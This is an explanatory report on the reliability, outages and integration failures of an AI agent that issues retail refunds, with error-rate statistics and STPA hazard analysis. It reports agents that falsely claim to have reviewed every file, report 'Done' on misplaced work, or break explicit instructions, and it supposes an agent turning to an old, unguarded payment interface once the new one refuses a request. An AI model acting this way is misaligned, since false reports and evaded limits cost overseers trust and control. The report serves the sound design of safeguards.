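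Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years of releases. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents also tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

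Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at telling which tasks they had failed. Discrimination on the tracker ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, not far above chance. On tau-bench, most models' confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. A rule such as "send the case to a clerk if the agent is less than 80% sure" would therefore be a weak control.

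The tracker's 15 agents tolerated technical faults better than rewording. On average, they kept about 97% of their accuracy under injected faults, 95% with altered tool formats and 86% with reworded instructions. The retailer's customers will phrase the same complaint in hundreds of ways, so the rewording result is the most worrying.

The result for faults is also weaker than it looks. In the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About 10.5% of the injected faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after the retries. With faults injected into a fifth of calls, the agent would face a lasting failure in about 2% of all calls.

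Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on tau-bench. Recent models broke fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare. These results are directly relevant to the refund agent, but they come from only 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and the researchers tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold might produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. The agents may also look better than they would in practice, because the tests used a temperature of zero and organisations often use a higher setting.

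Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would make all this redundant, because it would also be consistent and could truthfully express complete confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy, and that two models with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. In their article on the preprint, they estimate that unpredictability would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. For the retailer, that means between one bad case a day and one every 100 days.

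The reply is convincing for current agents, but the threshold surely depends on the task. A retailer might accept ten unpredictable errors a day if each cost $20 and it could recover the money, but it would not accept ten disclosures of customers' addresses. The authors also concede that slower progress in reliability need not be slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

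### Newer models and live use

Models released since the middle of 2026 are more capable, but they still solve many tasks only some of the time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and nine on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 25 at least once and one every time. The researchers chose tasks that current models found hard, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would handle refunds correctly. The comparison still matters when choosing a model, because an agent that pays customers gets one attempt per case. The retailer might prefer a model that solves fewer tasks but repeats its successes more often.

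Agents also still misreport their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A summary such as "I checked all the customer's previous claims" is therefore poor evidence that the agent did so.

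Much of a false report can be true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The equivalent for the retailer would be an agent that calculates a refund correctly, issues it on the wrong order and confirms it to the customer.

Evidence from live use is scarcer, and the largest body of it concerns programming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%. About 90% wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust rather than causing lasting damage. Such episodes became less frequent over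 time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

These figures leave out any error that a developer missed or fixed without reporting. Developers also watch an agent's work more closely than a retailer's customers can. A customer who receives too little may complain, but one who receives too much probably won't, so counting complaints would underestimate the errors in customers' favor.

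### Estimating an organisation's own error rate

No benchmark contains the retailer's policy, customers or database, so the retailer has to measure the agent's error rate itself. It can draw a random sample of closed cases and run the agent on them in a copy of its systems, where no payment leaves the company. The sample should span the year, because the error rate in a quiet March is a poor guide to the rate when customers return Christmas presents.

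Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case. The clerk's original decision is a starting point, but it may be wrong. The audit that found fault with nearly half of tau-bench's airline tasks shows that answer keys can be unreliable. Two clerks could decide each sampled case separately and discuss any disagreement.

Grading should rely on records rather than the agent's account. The payment table shows the amount and the recipient, and the log of tool calls shows whether the agent made the required checks. Advani found that models asked to judge success by reading the conversation mistook confident closing messages for success. On tau2-bench, none of these judges scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

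The team can run some cases several times, rewording the customer's message in some of the runs, to see whether the same cases fail each time. If they do, the team can look for a shared cause, such as split deliveries. If different cases fail each time, the team will have to rely on checks that cover every case.

The number of trials determines how rare an error the team can rule out. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

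p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. At 1,000 cases a day, zero failures in 300 trials is still compatible with almost ten errors daily. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

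The trials must be independent, and repeated runs of the same case are not. If the team runs 60 cases five times each and the five runs always agree, it has learned about only 60 cases, and the bound is nearly 5%. For bounding a rare error, 300 different cases are more useful than 60 cases run five times each.

The team should calculate a separate error rate for each severity class. The table shows an illustrative trial in which the agent handled 3,000 past cases once each.

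| Severity class | Example | Errors found | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Errors per day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily corrected | Reply gives the wrong delivery date | 60 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 25 |
| Money lost | Refund on the wrong order | 12 | 0.4% | 0.65% | 6 or 7 |
| Impossible to undo | Customer's address sent to a stranger | 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 1 |

The overall error rate is 2.4%, and most of the errors are wrong dates. No disclosures occurred in the trial, but a rate of one a day is still possible. Showing that they happen less than once a month would take about 90,000 test runs without a disclosure. Preventing the agent from writing to any address except the one on the order would take far less work.

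These rates go into the worksheet's likelihood column, where they help set priorities. They apply only to the model, instructions and tools that the team tested, so the team needs to run the sample again if any of these change, even if a new model scores higher on every public benchmark.

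## What happens when the model provider is unavailable?

A model's error rate only covers the time when the model is available. The refund agent calls its hosted model at each of about eight steps, so if the provider goes down, every open case stops at its current step and new cases queue up.

### Forms of unavailability

A provider can fail its customers in several ways, and each looks different from the retailer's side.

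| Condition | What the retailer's software receives | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Total outage | Errors or silence for every request | Stop starting cases and let them queue |
| Partial outage | Errors for one model, feature or connection | Hold only the cases that need it |
| Rate limit | Refusals above a quota of requests | Send requests more slowly |
| Degraded answers | Normal replies, more of them wrong | Hold payments and check recent cases |
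| Changed model | Normal replies, different decisions | Repeat the trial on past cases |
| Retired model | Errors for every request, permanently | Move to a replacement the team has tested |
| Lost account | Errors for every request, and perhaps no way to log in | Use a fallback outside that account |

On 11 November 2026, customers of OpenAI's Workspace Agents, a service for running agents in a company's workspace, could no longer start new runs. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status updates, reports that the fault lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes, from 22:50 UTC to 08:32 the next morning. OpenAI posted one update at the start and one at the end, so in between customers had little basis for deciding whether to wait or call in staff.

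A partial outage can stop a workflow even when the model itself is working. On its status page for November, Anthropic (2026) reported that many requests to the mail and calendar tools in its Microsoft 365 connector failed over a period of more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. In a separate incident that week, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. A skipped task is easy to miss because it may leave no error message.

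Partial faults can also affect permissions. IsDown's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026) records a fault that stopped some connectors from changing data, which is inconvenient but safe. An earlier IsDown notice (2025) records a more worrying fault. For about 21 hours, some business customers found features missing, or enabled although they had been switched off. If the retailer relies on a provider's setting to restrict its agent, the worksheet needs a row for that setting failing and leaving the agent unrestricted.

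Degraded answers are harder to notice than an outage because the workflow keeps running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine traffic-routing change raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The other two disrupted how the model chose words, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic didn't begin the investigation that found the faults until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

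If each of the refund agent's requests had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 62 of the day's 1,000 cases would include at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁸ ≈ 6.2%). Anthropic's routing tended to keep follow-up requests on the same server, so the number of affected cases would probably be closer to eight, with several misrouted requests in each. A daily replay of 50 cases with known answers would send about 400 requests, of which perhaps three would be misrouted. The replay would reveal a large decline in quality but could easily miss one this small. The retailer can also watch for sudden shifts in the share of claims refused or the average refund.

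Sometimes the provider deliberately changes or retires a model. If the retailer's software requests a model by a general name that always points to the latest version, the agent can start making different decisions when a new version is released. Requesting a fixed version prevents this until the provider retires that version, after which every request fails. The failures look like an outage, but they continue until the retailer switches to another model. The worksheet should include the retirement date, if the provider has announced one, and the time needed to test a replacement.

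On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended an entire account belonging to Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) states that Railway regained access within ten minutes of identifying the cause. The outage still lasted about eight hours because disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery. Some customers waited longer, including siriuswitje (2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*), who still had no working database a week later because the interruption had corrupted a log that the database needed to start.

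Google had published no explanation for the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it. A model provider could suspend the retailer just as abruptly, for example if an automated misuse check wrongly attributed a batch of threatening customer e-mails to the retailer. Switching to another model in the same account would not help.

### How often providers fail

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their uptime, the share of time a service was available, usually measured over 90 days. The figures below come from OpenAI's (2026) and Anthropic's (2026) status pages and from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which collected both companies' figures on 4 September 2026. The last column converts them to a 30-day month.

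| Service | Period | Uptime | Equivalent downtime per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 26 minutes |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 6 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |

OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across models and types of customer, so the retailer's model may have done worse. OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes, as Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. They applied the same formula to Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models. The API had 25 outages between July 2023 and August 2024, all partial. Together these lasted 1,675 minutes, which the formula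 reduced to 502. A customer whose requests all failed during them would have lost the full 1,675 minutes, or almost 28 hours.

Counting every disruption at full length gives a much higher figure. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 709 disruptions at 17 model companies that could affect developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of them, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Each total is a little over 5% of the period, compared with the 0.83% that the worst figure in the table implies.

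The two measures are compatible because a disruption in the registry might affect only one model or a fraction of requests, and some disruptions may overlap. The retailer's own downtime is probably between the two, and its log of failed requests is the best way to measure it.

Anthropic's disruptions averaged 2.8 hours and OpenAI's 5.1 hours. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in older data, where ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. The difference matters when choosing a provider because frequent short outages interrupt more cases halfway, while a long outage builds a larger queue.

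The refund agent needs the order database and the payment interface as well as the model. If each of these three services is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available together 98.5% of the time (0.995³), which means nearly 11 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Independence is the cautious assumption, because if the three always failed together, the monthly total would be only 3.6 hours. The payment interface belongs in this calculation because banks have outages too. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in one week of November 2026, which a US senator's office linked to botched security patches.

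A monthly total does not show how the downtime is distributed. Twenty short outages would hardly delay refunds, but a single outage of 9.7 hours would leave about 400 cases waiting (1,000 ÷ 24 × 9.7), assuming customers write at a steady rate. At ten minutes per case, clerks would need 67 hours to clear them, which is a full shift for more than eight people. If the agent cleared them instead and could handle 1,250 cases a day, new cases would take up 1,000 of that capacity, so the backlog would shrink by only 250 a day and last more than a day and a half.

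### A refund interrupted halfway

A short outage can do more damage than a long one if it happens between an action and the record of that action. Suppose the agent requests a $45 refund for a broken kettle through the payment interface. The refund goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent receives only an error, so it tries again. The payment interface checks each refund separately against the price of the order, so it accepts both, and the customer gets $90.

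A model outage can also cause a duplicate payment. If the model fails just after the payment and the software has saved nothing, the case may later restart and the agent may pay again. People make this mistake too. Anthropic told customers "There is no need to pay again" when purchases on Claude's website stalled on 14 November 2026.

At an illustrative five minutes per case, the refund agent has only three or four cases open at any moment. But APIStatus.watch counted 61 OpenAI incidents in 90 days. If every incident had stopped the agent, they would have interrupted about 210 cases, about 26 of them at the payment step. Most of the incidents would not have stopped it, so the real number would be lower, but the retailer should still expect this failure.

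The usual remedy is a unique request identifier, or idempotency key. Before requesting the payment, the software creates and saves an identifier for that refund, perhaps from the case number and the item. It sends the identifier with the request, and the payment service stores it with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying a second time.

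This works only if every attempt uses the same identifier. Ordinary software should create it, because a model that retries a payment might make up a new one. A clerk who takes over the case needs to use the original too. The payment service has to keep identifiers for longer than any likely outage. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a case that resumes after that has no protection against a duplicate payment.

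Saved progress lets the software resume a case without repeating completed steps. It should record each planned action before sending the request, and the result after receiving the reply. If an action has no recorded result, the software should query the payment service for the outcome before doing anything else. It should also read the order again, because a clerk may have refunded the customer in the meantime.

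The software needs a time limit, after which it stops waiting and treats the result as unknown. The limit should be long enough that slow successes aren't mistaken for failures, but short enough that cases aren't left hanging. The right setting depends on the provider. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared companies that host openly available models. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts, but nearly 5% were at others. Some hosts also returned an error message or an empty reply with a code that normally means success, so the software has to check the reply's contents too.

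Retrying failed requests can make an outage worse. If the agent's software tries each request up to four times, and a gateway (software that passes requests on to model providers) does the same, one step can produce 16 requests. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested switching 100 conversations to a second provider with a strict rate limit. Retries at fixed intervals overwhelmed the limit and locked the system out. The system recovered when the software waited longer after each failure and varied the wait at random, so that the requests did not arrive together.

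The backlog can cause the same problem when service returns. The 400 waiting cases would need 3,200 model requests, which would take almost an hour at an illustrative limit of 60 a minute. Railway released its queued work gradually, but so many retries arrived at once that GitHub still limited Railway's requests, which temporarily blocked logins.

Finally, the retailer needs to compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the agent's case records every day and after each outage. This reconciliation finds customers who were refunded twice and those whose case is marked as refunded although no money moved.

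### What takes over

Agents in the Princeton study coped fairly well with brief faults, but retries don't help when a provider is down all night. The retailer then needs a fallback, a backup that takes over when a component fails.

Queueing is the cheapest option. It suits most refunds, which can wait ten hours, but not a request to stop a parcel that leaves in the morning. The retailer should decide in advance how long each type of case can wait. An automatic acknowledgement would also help, because a customer who hears nothing may write again and create a second case.

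Staff can do nearly all of the work by hand during an outage, provided enough of them still know how. After a year of handling only exceptions, clerks may have forgotten the order of the checks, and newer staff may never have learned it. The clerks' access to the payment system may also have lapsed.

Some evidence weighs against this worry. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. But those staff had continued to deal with customers while using it, whereas clerks get little practice once an agent takes over refunds. The retailer could keep clerks in practice by sending them 3% of cases every day, which would take five staff hours and also provide human decisions to compare with the agent's. Rehearsing an outage would show whether that was enough practice.

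Fixed rules in ordinary software can settle the simplest cases without a model. For example, the retailer might automatically refund an order under $50 if the courier has recorded the parcel as lost and the customer has made no other claim that year. Wu's study of programs that trade automatically on blockchains illustrates the advantage of not calling a model. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, a third fewer developers than usual released new trading programs, but the programs already running kept trading as normal.

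If the rules could settle 30% of refund cases, the backlog after a 9.7-hour outage would fall from 400 to 280. But the rules cannot interpret an unusual complaint, and anyone who learns them could wait for a publicly announced outage to exploit them. Capping the total refunds issued under the rules would limit the loss.

A second model can handle the widest range of cases without staff, but it takes the most preparation. It may interpret the refund policy differently or send a tool the wrong order number more often, so it needs its own trial on past cases. Until that trial is done, the retailer could let it sort and summarise cases while clerks approve the payments.

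Switching models halfway through a case adds another way to fail. Pandey and Singh simulated 750 switches. The second model could use an earlier fact in 99.2% of them when the software passed on the whole conversation, but almost never when it passed on only the latest message. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, a gateway company, and their comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because they describe rival gateways as forwarding the identical request, which normally contains the whole history. The risk seems greatest if the first provider holds the only copy of the conversation.

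A gateway can also introduce errors. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault that corrupted the data in tool calls while every standard health check passed. At the retailer, such a fault could corrupt the amount or order number in a payment request. It would be safer to give the second model only new cases and leave interrupted ones for a clerk, or for the first model once it is available again.

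### When the fallback has the same weakness

Two providers that are each available 99.5% of the time would both be down for only about a minute a month if they failed independently (0.005² × 720 hours), but they may depend on the same cloud supplier. Wu found that faults at an upstream cloud supplier accounted for 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause, although 95% of companies' status reports gave no cause. If both providers use the same cloud, and 27% of their downtime comes from faults there that stop both, they would be down together for nearly an hour a month.

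ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause.

Still, the companies are not entirely independent. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" after the outage (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Three months earlier, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Anthropic was renting one of SpaceX's data centres. A retailer that used Claude with Grok as its fallback might therefore depend on SpaceX for both.

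Services can also share dependencies outside the data centre. A November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for about a fifth of the world's sites, affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). GitLab's *Incident Review* describes a faulty change at Google Cloud that affected storage, network addresses, identity management and more than 40 other services. If the retailer's clerks sign in through the same identity service as the agent, a fault there would stop both the agent and the manual fallback.

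Railway had spread its customers' software across Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own machines. When Google suspended Railway's account, the software on the other two kept running, but within about half an hour users began to lose access to it. Railway's network used saved copies of its routes, and when these expired, it could get new ones only from a system hosted at Google. Railway had tested that system against the loss of several machines, but this did not protect it against the loss of the whole account.

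The retailer can look for similar problems by listing what the main system and each fallback need, including the cloud, gateway, login service and credential store. Anything a fallback shares with the main system is a possible common cause (one fault that disables several parts or safeguards). Suppliers may not disclose everything, so a blank entry should count as a possible match.

### What the EU requires of financial firms

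EU law requires financial firms to plan for supplier failure. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations even when an outside technology supplier does the work. The firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier, and whether it already depends heavily on that supplier or a closely connected one.

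For these functions, the Act also requires an exit strategy that covers supplier failure and declining service quality. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, and must document, test and periodically review its exit plans. The contract must include an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

The Act does not cover an ordinary retailer, although it may cover the retailer's payment provider. An exit plan would still be useful for the refund agent. The retailer should keep the agent's instructions, case records and test cases somewhere it can reach without its provider account, and compare the time needed to switch with the notice it can expect. If testing a replacement takes three weeks and the provider gives two weeks' notice, clerks would have to handle the third week's 7,000 cases, which would take almost 1,170 hours.

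## How do connections between the agent and other systems fail?

An outage usually produces an error message, but a faulty integration often returns a normal-looking reply with the wrong contents, and the agent carries on with the case. Sometimes one part is clearly at fault, such as a database in which a field has been renamed. FMEA tends to miss the other cases, in which every part works as designed but the combination causes harm.

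### Plain faults

Suppose the retailer renames the "amount paid" field in its order database to "order total". The database also holds the price of each item without delivery. An ordinary program looks up the old name, finds nothing and stops. The agent reads the reply as text and uses whichever field seems to fit. It will usually choose correctly, but it may take the item price and refund $40 instead of $45. The payment interface will accept this because it rejects only amounts that are too high.

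A renamed field in a request is easier to catch than one whose meaning has changed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes software that checks the tool name, required fields and structure of each call, then sends any errors back to the model for repair. This handles wrong names, but not changes in meaning when the name stays the same.

A change in date format can go unnoticed for longer with an agent than with a conventional program. If the courier starts writing the day first, a program that expects the month first will reject every date after the 12th, because there is no 13th month. That covers 221 days of the year, so the fault would be noticed within a fortnight. An agent can read 25/12 as 25 December and continue. It may then read a delivery date of 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and refuse a return that is well within the 30-day limit.

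A connection can fail when the other system changes its units. If a payment service switches from dollars to cents, a request for 45 pays 45 cents instead of 45 dollars, whether an agent or a conventional program sent it. A conventional program would make this mistake every time, and complaints would arrive within hours. An agent might adjust in some cases and not in others, leaving scattered errors that are harder to trace to one cause.

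A program catches stale data only if someone has set a maximum age for records. With that rule, it stops when a record is too old, whereas an agent may see the date and use the record anyway. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed recorded tool replies to five agent configurations, altering one reply at a time. In one test, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as the latest figure. On average, the agents passed five of the ten stale-data tests, although all five passed every test in which a field visibly failed to match. Retrying raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten but did little for stale data, presumably because a second request fetches the same old record. The researchers wrote the stale-data tests themselves and used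 fairly old models, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

A system can return an incomplete result and still report success. For example, an agent might ask for all of a customer's past claims and receive the first 20 of 50 with a success code. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 mishandled at least one without returning an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, giving totals up to 691 times too large. Six of the 14 databases where page size could be tested returned fewer records than requested. Conventional software can also miss these failures, but a programmer writes the request once and can test it against a known answer. An agent writes new requests for each case, so it can misname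 a filter in any of them.

An agent chooses which tool to call by reading the tools' descriptions, so a bad description can mislead it. An ordinary program doesn't have this problem because its programmer has already chosen which function it calls. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found wrong meanings for parameters in 3,449 and no description of what a tool returns in 3,093. If the description of the retailer's "cancel order" tool omits that cancelling also refunds the customer, the agent may cancel an order and then issue a second refund. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which an attacker can exploit.

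Finally, an old interface may lack the safeguards of its replacement. The retailer might have added the $200 limit to the second version of its payment interface but left the first running for an old returns page. A conventional program keeps calling the address its programmer wrote, but if the new version rejects an agent's request, the agent may find the old version in the documentation and try it. The obvious remedy is to switch off the old version, or at least deny the agent's credential access to it. A later section covers the case of PocketOS, a software company, which involved an old deletion interface.

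### Why a warning is not enough

Agents notice some of these faults, but the 59% detection rate for plausible wrong values, mentioned earlier, overstates how often. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which ran those tests on six models, found that the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Asking the agent in the prompt to check each result made no difference. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than simpler models from the same families.

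An agent may continue even after a clear warning. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server ignored or misapplied a condition but reported success. Seven openly available models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs.

The researchers then had the software around the model check each count by sending extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that do not, must equal the total. Suppose a customer has 12 orders and the agent queries the database for how many the retailer has refunded. If the database ignores the filter, it will return 12 for refunded orders and 12 for orders not refunded. These add up to 24 instead of 12, so the agent cannot rely on the count.

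When the software attached the failed check to the reply as a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Telling the models that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the figure ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the suspect count, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. For three versions of GPT-5.6, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%, so newer models still need the check.

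Most of the improvement came from agents declining to answer rather than finding the right number. A clerk at the retailer would have to handle each request the agent declined. The check also did less well on real databases. In a test on nine of them, with one filter name altered in the documentation, it reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler rule, which rejects any request containing a parameter that isn't on the database's published list, reduced them to 21.0%, so the retailer should probably start with that rule.

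### When every part works

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not leave them. A rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries' motion triggered it. No part of the car had failed, so an analyst examining the car part by part would have found no failure to record.

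System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with what people could lose and works back to the decisions that could cause it. It has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses, meaning anything of value that the people concerned could lose, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the refund agent, the losses might be money and customers' privacy and goodwill. One hazard is that a customer has received more than the retailer owes. "The model misreads the policy" is a cause, not a hazard, and listing it now would draw attention away from other causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "no customer receives more than the retailer owes".

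Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the process and what information comes back. At the retailer, two managers set the refund policy, the agent applies it by sending commands to the payment interface, and a supervisor approves large payments. Information returns as payment confirmations, order records and complaints. Every controller needs a process model, which is a picture of the situation that it uses to make decisions. The agent's process model is whatever the AI model's input contains at that step.

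The third step is to examine each command for ways it could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four kinds. The table applies them to the refund agent's payment command, using illustrative examples.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent closes a valid claim as refunded but never sends the payment | A case can close as refunded only when the payment record shows the refund |
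| Given when it causes harm | The agent refunds a kettle that the warehouse has already replaced | The payment interface refuses a refund on an item with a replacement order |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent refunds a returned coat before the warehouse has inspected it | The payment interface requires the inspection record first |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A refund has to go partly to a gift card and partly to a bank card, and the agent stops after the first payment or sends a third | Software compares the total paid with the amount owed before the case closes |

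The last kind hardly applies to a single payment, which happens all at once, but it does to a refund made in several parts.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could occur. In the case of the replaced kettle, the warehouse system automatically sends a new one when the courier reports damage. The customer also writes in, and the agent reads the order, confirms the damage and issues a refund. The customer now has both a kettle and a refund, although the warehouse system followed its rule, the agent followed the policy, and the payment interface correctly confirmed that the refund was below $200 and no more than the price. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting commands and missing communication between controllers among the causes to look for, and this case has both. An FMEA of the payment tool would probably miss this failure because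 the tool worked correctly.

### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list events, change an event and send e-mail. A user books an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent's e-mail to the user's colleagues reveals the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and each tool works correctly. The agent asks for approval, but the user approves the new time without seeing the e-mail.

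Analysts first identify the stakeholders, the people the agent affects, and what each of them values. They then define a loss for each value and translate each loss into a requirement and a rule that software can check.

| Step | For the user | For the other people invited |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Prompt news of changes |
| Loss | Private information gets out | They learn of a change too late |
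| Behaviour that could cause it | An e-mail includes private details | The agent moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| Requirement | Notices give only the essential details of the event unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies everyone invited |
| Rule | An e-mail may not contain data that is private from its recipient | One e-mail to each person invited must directly follow every change |

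The privacy requirement still leaves the model to judge what is private. The rule removes that judgement by treating the details of every event as private from anyone not invited to it, so no software has to recognise that the appointment is medical. Anything derived from private data is at least as private, so describing the appointment to an uninvited person as "a clinic visit" would also break the rule. This rule restricts data flow, while the rule about notices restricts the order of tool calls.

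The four groups of rules described earlier apply here too. Software keeps private data out of e-mails, requires a notice after each change, and allows the first notice to each person without asking the user. It asks the user about doubtful cases, such as whether to tell a colleague about the appointment.

The rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest a cautious option that blocks all e-mail once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this would also block the notices that must follow each change. They also suggest a more flexible option that hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail.

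To check that such rules can work together, the researchers described the agent in Alloy, a language for logical models of systems. Their model contained the tools, the labelled messages, and the steps at which a user could confirm something. Alloy's analyser then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside e-mail. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

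This demonstration tested feasibility and searched only sequences up to a set length, so it would miss a leak that needs a longer one. The result also assumes that every label is correct. The researchers checked a logical description, not a running agent, and left the software that would intercept real tool calls for later work. It may also be hard to tell which private facts influenced a sentence once a language model has read all of them together.

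*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that most rules don't need anything so elaborate. It examined 126 requirements for customer-service, in-car and medical-records agents. Ordinary software could enforce 93 (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the software-enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in software didn't reduce the share of tasks completed, perhaps because a blocked agent can try a permitted action instead.

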